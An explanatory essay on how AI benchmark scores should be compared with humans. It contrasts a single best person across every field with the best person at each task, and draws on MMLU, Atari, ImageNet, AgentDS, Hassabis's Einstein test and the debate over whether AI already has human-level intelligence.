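# Which human should AI be measured against? One person across every field or the best person at each task

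## The different humans an AI can be compared with

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score that people got on the same tasks. Readers who have never seen the test can't tell much from a score of 71 until they know whether people get 60 or 95.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, expresses such comparisons as percentages. It divides each year's best AI score by the human baseline, so 100% matches the baseline and 105% is 5% above it. One chart plots image recognition, reading comprehension, doctoral-level science questions and software engineering against a single line labelled "Human baseline". That baseline comes from crowd workers on some benchmarks and specialists with doctorates on others, and on at least one it doesn't come from any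 particular person or group. The same AI answers can therefore score above or below the line depending on which humans are chosen for the comparison.

The choice hardly matters for a chess engine, because it does only one task and the best human is whoever plays chess best. On a test that covers law, medicine and physics, "the best human" could mean the person with the highest overall score or the top scorer in each subject, and these can be very different standards.

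### Four comparators

The one-person baseline is the score of a single individual who attempts every task in every field, usually the individual with the highest average. That person may be a capable generalist with wide but shallower knowledge, or a specialist trained in one of the fields who also does respectably in the others. For many tests, nobody has measured this score. Few people will answer thousands of questions, and no single person can know the frontier of every field in a research-level test. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* makes this second point about FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

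The best-per-task baseline takes the best human's score on each task and averages those scores. A cardiologist might supply the answer on heart valves and a tax lawyer the answer on trusts, so the average isn't any one person's score. People who object that an AI "still loses to the experts" often have something like this baseline in mind. Researchers commonly estimate it with a pooled score, the share of tasks that at least one member of a panel solved, though lucky guesses also raise this score.

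The available-human baseline is the score of the person who would do the task if the AI did not. When a tenant has a question about a lease, that person may be the tenant or a friend who once rented a flat, but is seldom a property lawyer. This baseline therefore varies with place and budget even when the task stays the same.

A team is several people working on the same task, with some method for settling on one answer, sometimes just a vote. SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2019, gave a "human performance" figure for each of its ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traces these figures to majority votes, in some cases among five crowd workers. A vote can be more accurate than the typical voter because the majority outvotes mistakes that only a few people make, so the SuperGLUE figures are not equivalent to an ordinary person's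 scores.

Comparisons also require a choice about how skilled the people should be. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that places human and AI scores on a common scale, sorts people into average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers, and adds committees as another category. These labels don't specify which questions each person answers. If domain experts answer only the questions from their own fields, their combined score is a composite of specialists, whereas an expert who answers every question gets a one-person score, which is probably much lower.

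### A table of people against fields

Whether an AI outperforms humans can depend on which human it is compared with. In an invented example, three specialists each score 80 in their own field and 30 in the other two, a generalist scores 50 in all three fields, and an AI scores 65 in all three. The AI outscores the generalist in every field but scores below the specialist in each.

| | Law | Medicine | Physics | Average |
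|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 80 | 30 | 30 | 47 |
| Physician | 30 | 80 | 30 | 47 |
| Physicist | 30 | 30 | 80 | 47 |
| Generalist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best human in each field | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| AI | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The AI has a higher average than every person in the table, 15 points more than the generalist and 18 more than any specialist. But in every field, someone scores 15 points higher than the AI. "The AI is better than any human" and "the AI is worse than humans at everything" would each be a fair headline if the reader knew which human the writer meant.

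The available-human baseline could fall almost anywhere in this table, depending on who gets each task. It is 80 if every legal, medical and physics task reaches the right specialist, 50 if the generalist handles everything, and 30 if every task goes to a specialist from the wrong field. A team's score is harder to determine because it depends on how the members work together. Four people who always defer to the right colleague would score 80. They might score higher if one member's partial knowledge filled a gap in another's, or much lower if the most confident person won each argument.

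The example gives the three fields equal weight, and the one-person baseline is sensitive to that weighting. If law made up 70% of the test and the other two fields split the rest, the lawyer would average 65 and match the AI, even though everyone's scores in each field stayed the same. The best-per-task figure would still be 80.

### The two formulas

Write s(p, t) for the score of person p on task t, and let n be the number of tasks. The best single person and the best-per-task baseline are then:

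One-person baseline = maxₚ [ (1/n) Σₜ s(p, t) ]

Best-per-task baseline = (1/n) Σₜ [ maxₚ s(p, t) ]

Both formulas take averages and maximums over the same table, but in opposite order. The one-person baseline averages each person's scores across all tasks, then takes the highest average. The best-per-task baseline takes the highest score on each task, then averages those scores.

The best-per-task baseline is always at least as high as the single-person baseline. The person with the highest average, here the generalist, scores no higher on any task than the best score in the table for that task, so their average is no higher than the average of those best scores.

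The gap between the baselines is the average amount by which the best single person falls short of the best score on each task. In the table, the generalist falls short by 30 on every task, so the gap is 30. No shortfall can be negative, so the baselines are equal exactly when one person is best, or tied for best, at every task. This is always true of a test with a single task, but usually not of a broad test. For example, each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, was at least partly solved by two or more people, yet the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says that nobody is known to have scored 100%.

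The best single person's score also has a lower limit. If scores cannot go below zero, it is at least 1/n of the best-per-task baseline, where n is the number of fields. The score is this low when n equally good specialists each know nothing outside their own field. The gap can therefore be wider with more fields, but finding where real lawyers and physicists fall between the extremes requires data.

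An AI can beat the best-per-task baseline on average without beating the best person at every task. An AI that scored 100 in law, 100 in medicine and 45 in physics would average about 82, above the baseline of 80, but the physicist would still beat it by 35 points in physics.

Computer scientists use the same two quantities to compare programs. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) explains that for most hard computational problems, such as planning a delivery route, different programs do best on different instances. It calls the program with the best overall performance the "single best solver". The "virtual best solver" is a hypothetical selector that always picks the best program for each instance. *ASlib* (2015), a library of test data for this kind of research, defines both with maxima, as above. *Automated Algorithm Selection* uses quantities such as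 running time, where less is better, so its inequality points the other way.

Their survey also describes a useful measure, the fraction of the gap between the two solvers that a real selection system closes. The best systems have closed between 25% and 96% of that gap, depending on the problem. By the same measure, the AI in the table closes half of the human gap, since 65 is midway between 50 and 80.

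To match the virtual best solver, a system would have to know in advance which program suits each instance. Engineers can get close without that knowledge by running all the programs at once and stopping when one finishes, but then they need as many processors as programs. The human composite likewise reaches its 80 only if somebody always finds the right specialist and all the specialists are on call.

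### MMLU and its 89.8%

In 2020, AI models were overtaking the human baselines of language benchmarks within about a year of each benchmark's release. That year, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much broader test, usually called MMLU. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free sources, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

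The MMLU paper gives two human scores. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had no special training in the subjects and got 34.5% right. The "expert-level" score of approximately 89.8% is an estimate, and no panel of experts sat the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile accuracy on the real exams behind the questions where they had it, and made what they call "an educated guess" where they did not. For example, MMLU's Professional Medicine section uses questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination, on which a test-taker at the 95th percentile answers around 87% correctly.

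This is close to a best-per-task baseline, but it uses a strong candidate in each subject instead of the best one. One medical candidate in twenty scores above the 95th percentile, so the maximum there would be higher. The standard also varies by subject, because MMLU includes both high-school and medical questions, and reaching the 95th percentile among high-school students is different from reaching it among future doctors. The average includes guesses, so it is less precise than the decimal place in 89.8% suggests. Since different people took the different exams, the figure also doesn't show how one well-educated person would do across all 57 subjects.

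The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, scored 43.9%, nine points above the crowd workers and 46 below the estimated score for experts. Its results ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and were below expert level in all 57 subjects. This is a weaker form of the pattern in the invented table, with untrained people in place of the generalist. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 had unusual breadth but had mastered no subject, and suspected that humans master several subjects but have less breadth. They called the model "subhuman" in every subject, which is correct when it is compared with specialists, but its overall score was already above the crowd workers' average.

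Models have since passed both human figures. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that leading models routinely exceed 90% on MMLU, so the test no longer separates them. Stanford HAI lists MMLU among the benchmarks where AI meets or exceeds the human level. Researchers have moved on to harder versions such as MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question instead of four, but by early 2026 the top model had scored 91.2% on it.

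Some of the MMLU scores reflect familiarity with the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, meaning that the material was already online for models to learn from. Changing the surface form of questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A drop of that size would take a model scoring in the low nineties below 89.8%. The human figure of 89.8% is also uncertain, although it has come to be treated as firmer with use. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists it in its data as the score of a "Domain Expert", with a note that it is the authors' estimate.

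### Baselines since MMLU

Newer benchmarks more often test actual people, but they differ in whom they test and how they summarize the scores. *SciPredict* (2026), which measures how well models predict the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, matched each human participant's expertise to the subfields of the questions, so biologists guessing at physics did not lower the human score. The baseline therefore measures how well specialists do in their own subfields, not how well any one of them would do across all three sciences.

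*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests skill at designing machine-learning experiments and interpreting the results. It recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, had at least two people attempt each task, and used the best attempt on each as the human baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 exceeded this baseline, reaching comparable scores with less than half as much computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI, because its figure averages repeated runs while the human figure uses only the best attempt. However, the best of a few recruits is not the best researcher alive, and testing more people could only raise the human baseline or leave it unchanged.

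A baseline can also change after publication. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions, and its scoring compares how many actions an AI and a human need on each level. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public and a change of baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, mainly because one lucky early choice could set the standard. The median baseline is still a composite, since the median player may differ from level to level. Matching the median player is a much weaker claim than matching the second-best, but the switch, together with a change to the cap on level scores, moved results by only about half a percentage point.

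*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people formed the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers must also briefly justify summarising the human scores with any measure other than the mean or the one they used for the model.

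## The case for the best human at each task

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defends something close to the best-per-task baseline in his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term refers to AI with human-level ability across cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which human sets the level. Hassabis picks the best person in history for each ability, so an AGI would have to match Einstein in physics and Mozart in music.

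### One brain architecture

Hassabis gave his reasons in a May 2025 interview at Google's developer conference, which The Singju Post transcribed. He thinks people confuse two ideas when they talk about AGI. The first is what a typical person, or 90% of people, can do. He considers that an important milestone for the economy and suggests calling it "typical human intelligence". He reserves "AGI" for the second, which is whatever the human brain's architecture (the general design all human brains share) can do. He describes the standard as "Not one brain, but the same brain architecture", and his examples are Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie.

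The argument starts from the human brain, the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. To find out whether a machine has general intelligence, we should therefore compare it with the brain. But one person shows only a small part of what human brains can do, because each person becomes expert in just a few things. To see the whole range, we have to look across many people and include the rarest achievements.

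In January 2026 Hassabis described the scope of this standard in an interview with the journalist Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He said an AGI would have to propose a breakthrough conjecture, invent a new genre of art, and have the physical skill of elite athletes, which brings in robotics. Solving problems that other people have posed isn't enough for him, so an AI that solved open problems, where the best human score had been zero, would still not meet the standard.

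Hassabis also asks for consistency. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue won, but Kasparov impressed Hassabis more because he could compete with it at chess and also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics.

Hassabis is now Alphabet's chief scientist and chairs DeepMind's board. In October 2026, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reported that he still defines AGI by the brain's full cognitive range but now expects it within two to three years.

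In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) shortens the definition to an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

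Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a wide lead over the best humans, while Hassabis's definition of AGI requires only matching them. Hassabis is stricter about breadth, because Bostrom's "practically every" and "virtually all" allow exceptions. An AI that far outclassed every scientist and novelist but played football badly in a robot body could meet Bostrom's definition but not Hassabis's.

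### The Einstein test

Nobody can give Einstein or Mozart a benchmark, so a standard based on the best humans in history needs another kind of test. In IISc's *Fireside Chat*, a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, Hassabis proposed training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. News reports such as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* called this the "Einstein Test".

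The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff year. An AI with a 1911 cutoff would already have special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. It would also have his idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable on a small scale, which general relativity grew out of. In 2025, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis described a harder version with a cutoff of 1900, in which the AI would have to find both theories. In a third version, reported in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the AI has the knowledge of 1901 and must make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

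Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, besides relativity, he would look for feats in other fields, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. He would also test the AI on tens of thousands of tasks that humans can do to check for weak spots, then give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. This expert review is much closer to an ordinary benchmark that compares AI with the best human at each task, because each expert examines the AI in the field they know best.

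*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) turns the historical part into a fuller procedure. It proposes that an expert committee choose the breakthrough and that the AI receive a curated dataset containing only what was known before it. If the developers don't know which discovery the committee will pick, they can't prepare the AI for it. Removing all later knowledge is hard, however, because a modern footnote in a scanned book could give the answer away.

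Old text is also scarce. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a language model trained on historical writing. Its 1930 cutoff is too late to test whether it could discover relativity, but its developers wonder what a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover. They estimate that they could gather enough historical text to train a model comparable to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, but a 1911 cutoff would leave them with less text.

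According to Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a short Croatian news item, attempts such as Machina Mirabilis have failed to derive relativity or quantum physics from early twentieth-century knowledge. That is weak evidence about today's best models. A model restricted to old text may fail because it can't invent or because it had too little to learn from, and current versions of the test don't distinguish between these explanations.

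### What an AI adds to the specialists

A practical argument also supports the best-per-task baseline. Society already has cardiologists, tax lawyers and physicists, so an AI extends what people can do only on tasks where it outperforms every human. For example, an AI that reads heart scans less accurately than the best cardiologist doesn't raise the accuracy that medicine can reach. This argument doesn't depend on claims about brains or on how AGI is defined.

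The formulas for the baselines extend easily to this argument. Write a(t) for the AI's score on task t, and suppose that each task goes to whichever is better, the AI or the best human. The improvement over specialists working without the AI is then:

Gain = (1/n) Σₜ max(0, a(t) − maxₚ s(p, t))

In the invented table of three fields, the AI's gain is zero because it loses to a specialist in each. The other invented AI, which beat the specialists by 20 points in both law and medicine but lost to the physicist, has a gain of about 13. Its average is only 2 points above the best-per-task baseline, so comparing averages understates what it adds. An AI that scored 82 in every field would have almost the same average but a gain of only 2.

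Like the baseline, the formula is based on the assumption that the right specialist is available, so it doesn't measure how much an AI that scores 65 in law may help a tenant who can't afford a lawyer. The argument is strongest for frontier research, where the best people are often already working on the problem and a second-best answer adds little.

### Atari and ImageNet

Two older cases show how much an AI's result can depend on whether researchers compared it with the best human or with whoever took the test.

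*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2015) reports that a program called DQN learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, from the screen image and the score. The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's average is 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the games.

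In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earned about 2 points, the human tester averaged 32 and DQN 401. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN scores 1,327%. But the highest possible score is 864, and people have reached it. If 864 is the 100% mark instead, DQN scores 46% and the tester less than 4%.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the tester with human world records across the whole set of games. It also removed the cap on playing time, since some records take hours to set. DQN's stronger successors still fell well short of the records on most games, although they had been called "superhuman" for beating one tester with two hours of practice.

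AI has since improved against both baselines, though by very different amounts. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games of an enlarged set. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues reported in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) that their system averaged more than 10,000% of the standard human score, but it had broken the human world record in only 24 of the 57 games. Very high scores on a few games had raised the average, which hid how many records still stood.

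The ImageNet challenge, an annual competition in recognising photographs, also had a human baseline drawn from very few people. Programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each picture belonged to. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), measured human error with two annotators. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of them wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 more and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of the first annotator's images wrong, so it did worse than that annotator but would have done much better than the second.

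The first annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he recalled that he took about a minute per image and had to learn to tell many dog breeds apart. He was a motivated generalist, and a dog-show judge would probably have done better on the dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated a more demanding human benchmark from the images both annotators had labelled, of which there were at most 258. When they counted an image as wrong only if both people missed it, the error fell to 2.4%.

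The 5.1% error rate became known as human-level performance, and programs passed it within months. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94%, and its subtitle refers to surpassing human-level performance. The winning program in 2017, the challenge's last year, had an error of about 2.3%, slightly below even the pooled figure.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to label the pictures and accepted more than one correct label where a picture showed several things. Only that year's newest programs matched the best of the five, and people were still ahead on the 590 categories of inanimate objects. The programs matched a better-prepared person on a fairer version of the task five years after they passed Karpathy's score.

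### AgentDS

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent comparison with more people. It was a data science competition with 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as estimating the shelf life of food or detecting insurance fraud. Over ten days, 29 teams with 80 members in total submitted solutions. Luo and colleagues then ran AI systems on the same problems and worked out where each would have placed.

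On a problem with n entrants, the entrant in place r receives (n + 1 − r)/n, so first place is always worth 1. The best-per-task baseline, a composite of the best entrant on every problem, would therefore score exactly 1 overall. The best actual team scored 0.860, so even that team didn't come first on every problem.

| Entrant | Overall score | Place among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best entrant on each problem (composite) | 1.000 | none |
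| Best team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code | 0.458 | 10th |
| Julius AI | 0.382 | 11th |
| Median team | 0.156 | middle |

The three named products are AI agents, which write code, run it and revise it without human help. All three did far better than the median team and far worse than the best. The median was easy to beat because teams received zero for every problem they skipped.

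Individual results were more uneven. GPT-5.5, which had to write a complete solution from a single prompt, scored 0.933 on the shelf-life problem, ahead of nearly every team, but close to zero on several other problems. No AI system reached the top quarter of entrants on every problem.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to knowledge of the field. The agents tended to run standard methods on the main table of data and made poor use of the accompanying images and documents. In the healthcare problems, several teams compared patients' vital signs with medically defined normal ranges that were not in the data.

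The design of AgentDS favoured the teams in some ways. The organisers built problems on which standard methods would do badly, and checked that those methods did. Teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem, while each agent had ten minutes. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than Opus 5.5, which exceeded the human baseline in TasteVal. AgentDS is therefore good evidence that those agents, in ten minutes, were well below the best entrants, but much weaker evidence about what AI can do with more time.

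The teams could also use any AI tools they liked. None worked without AI, so the competition can't show how good the people were alone. The best-per-task baseline will increasingly have this problem. If the best specialists all use AI, an AI working alone has to beat a specialist plus another AI, and the baseline rises with each new model.

### The objection that no person passes

No human meets this standard. Even Einstein did not compose like Mozart. If AGI means human-level intelligence, a definition that excludes every human seems to have the wrong name. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues have pressed this objection. Elon Musk made a related one, according to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, published by the Greek news site NewsNowGR. He reportedly argued that Einstein was so exceptional that the Einstein test defines superintelligence.

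Kantrowitz put much the same point to Hassabis in January 2026. Hassabis answered that individual humans have done these things, so they are rare but possible for a human brain. He would save "superintelligence" for abilities that no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites. On this view, the standard is meant to describe what humanity can do rather than what one person can do. It is therefore unsurprising that no individual meets it, just as no individual holds every athletics record.

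This reply works well for the practical argument, which is about whether an AI can do something that no specialist can. That question compares the AI with humanity as a whole, so it doesn't matter that human abilities are spread over many people.

Comparing AI with the best person at each task works less well for the argument from brain architecture. Einstein and Mozart show that human brains can do great physics and write great music, but not that one brain can do both, because each man spent years on his own subject. The closest equivalent for AI would be a single design that developers could train into a great physicist in one copy and a great composer in another. Hassabis asks for more than that, namely one system that can potentially do it all.

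A defender could say that people specialise because life is short and learning is slow, and that a machine that can train on a whole library isn't limited in this way. That may be a good reason to expect more of machines, but it is a claim about what machines should be able to do, and neither the history of human genius nor Hassabis's admiration for Kasparov supports it. Kasparov was the best in the world at chess but only competent at driving, so he too would fail a standard that requires matching the best person at each task.

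## The case for one person across every field

In a 2026 Comment in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors from machine learning, linguistics and data science argue that we should compare AI with individual people, and that by this comparison it already has general intelligence. They reject the best-per-task standard because no individual could meet it (Chen, Belkin et al., *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*).

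### What "a human" means

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes: a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". But "a human" is ambiguous. If it means the top expert at each task, no individual qualifies. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry but was no number theorist, and Einstein spoke no Mandarin. Chen and colleagues conclude that a definition that excludes nearly all humans must describe something other than general intelligence.

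That conclusion depends on the premise, which Chen and colleagues state openly, that humans have general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, identified this as the important step. If someone holds that even people lack general intelligence, the best-per-task baseline is a consistent standard that nobody has met yet. Chen and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

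Chen and colleagues use breadth and depth as the standard, rather than the top expert. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that breadth means abilities across several domains, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues give no exact threshold and rely on clear cases. People have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it even though it calculates better than anyone. A system can qualify even if it makes errors, thinks differently from humans or doesn't surpass them.

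Chen and colleagues also want to judge machines and people by the same rules of evidence. We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads.

### Three levels of evidence

The Comment sorts the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. It is named after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine try to pass as human in a text conversation. In a March 2025 experiment mentioned by Johnson, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real humans.

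The expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the leading large language models (LLMs) had reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't require the superhuman level, because few humans reach it. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

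The expert level is more than the Comment's argument requires, since most people have neither an olympiad medal nor a doctorate. Hassabis's Einstein test belongs to the superhuman level. Weeks before the Comment appeared, Fortune (2026) reported his view that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and the Comment comes from their different standards for AGI, so the same test results could support both views.

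### How high a bar follows

The argument is a reason to reject the best-per-task baseline as a test of general intelligence, but it doesn't justify the one-person baseline, which only the highest-scoring individual reaches. If all ordinary adults are generally intelligent, the test has to be one they can all pass.

In the invented table of three fields, each specialist averages about 47, so a bar on average score that all four people clear can be no higher than that. If all four had to clear the bar in every field separately, it could be no higher than 30, which is each specialist's score outside their own field.

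The kind of bar we choose matters, because an AI that scored 90 in law, 90 in medicine and 15 in physics would also average 65 but fail the field-by-field bar in physics. Chen and colleagues describe breadth and depth but leave open how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

Einstein's lack of Mandarin raises another difficulty, because he could presumably have learned it. If the tasks "a human can do" include those a person could learn, ordinary people can do far more than their present skills suggest. Nobody could become the top expert in everything, but most people could pass a test of learning new things, and an AI that stops learning after its training might not. Chen and colleagues mainly discuss the speed of learning. They point out that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who reached it in a single year. That is a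 fair answer to the complaint that AI learns slowly, but it doesn't address the complaint that AI stops learning. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* reports that in September 2025 Hassabis named continual learning as a missing component.

### Replies to the Comment

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their letter in Nature, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, they write. In their view, the models of early 2026 fell short of that standard because they had no lasting goals of their own, struggled with long tasks and relied on people to set up and correct their work.

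Marcus and his co-authors also accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking task scores for intelligence. A benchmark tests narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train a model on very similar material. A person and a model may also reach the same answer in different ways. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident rating even if the input mentioned the uncertainty.

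This reply is harder for Chen and colleagues to answer than a defence of the best-per-task baseline. Ordinary people have flexible competence, so a definition based on it doesn't exclude them, and the examples of Curie and Einstein don't count against it. The reply is weaker on whether AI falls short. It cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. The remark about long tasks is also dated. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

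The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to using the same rules of evidence for people and machines. In a grocery store, he writes on Daily Nous, a quick look is enough to tell that fruit was grown. If we knew that many people were busy making convincing fakes, a quick look would not be enough. In the same way, good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in a human, whose brain we know to be like ours, and weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce such answers. Maudlin adds that an enormous look-up table could in principle give all the right replies without being intelligent.

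In a related letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, but engineers know that a language model works by predicting tokens, which are small pieces of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain the model's behaviour without mentioning intelligence. But a complete account of the brain would also explain human behaviour, and we would hardly conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci exempts humans because the concept of intelligence comes from them, so most of the argument depends on that exemption.

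Both objections are about whether good performance shows intelligence. They matter less to someone who only wants to know whether an AI outperforms a person on a set of tasks, since a look-up table that diagnosed every patient correctly would still outperform the physician.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) attacks the comparison with one person more directly. Chen and colleagues don't expect AI to match number theorists at number theory, because no human has mastered every discipline. The commenter thinks this allowance is too generous, because AI has memory, data and energy that no human has. The commenter likens the comparison to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight, and suggests that a fairer opponent might be a human with the same demands on energy and space.

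This complaint is reasonable if we want to know how efficiently a system thinks, but less persuasive if we want to know what it can do. We judge a crane by what it can lift, even though it uses more power than a weightlifter. Still, the complaint suggests that a machine's lead over one person on a broad test may owe a lot to memory.

Choosing which tasks to count is also a problem. Some critics say that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues answer that this is a human-centred bias, since we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this answer puzzling because Chen and colleagues' starting definition itself refers to what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien might be intelligent and still not meet the definition.

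### "PhD-level" in everything

AI companies were comparing their models with highly educated people well before the Comment. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company. Musk first called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", then "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute later "better than Ph.D. level". R&D World quotes a version of the claim that is limited to academic questions but covers "every subject, no exceptions".

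OpenAI launched GPT-5 the following month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need", according to Pique Newsmagazine. He had compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He also described GPT-5 as several experts rather than one, calling it "a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here*.

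Such statements run together two claims. Write a(f) for the AI's score in field f, S(f) for the score of a typical specialist in that field, and s(p, f) for the score of person p:

Specialist claim: a(f) ≥ S(f) for every field f

One-person claim: the average of a(f) over all fields is higher than the average of s(p, f), for every person p

For the AI in the invented table, the one-person claim is true and the specialist claim is false in all three fields. An AI that matched a typical specialist in every field would also have a higher average than almost anyone, except perhaps a polymath close to doctoral level in most subjects. The specialist claim is therefore much stronger.

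Musk's remark about graduate students could be either the one-person claim or the specialist claim. He may have been adding up each student's results across all disciplines, which is the one-person claim, and a physics student would then lose mainly on the law and medicine questions. Or he may have meant that Grok 4 beats almost all physics students at physics, almost all law students at law and so on, which is the specialist claim. "Every subject, no exceptions" points to the specialist claim, and so does Altman's "any area you need", since a user with a legal question wants someone who knows the law.

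The two claims also need different evidence. An overall score is enough for the one-person claim if we know how individual people do on the same questions. The specialist claim needs a separate comparison in each field, and it fails if the model does worse than the specialist in any of them. At the Grok 4 launch, xAI said its model had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very advanced problems. That put it ahead of other models, but it doesn't establish either claim about people.

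Hassabis objected to this kind of language at the All-In Summit in September 2025. Windows Central quotes him calling it "nonsense" to describe the models as "PhD intelligences", because they had some abilities at that level but didn't perform at it across the board. Futurism reports his example that chatbots could still make mistakes in high school maths and simple counting if a question was put in a certain way.

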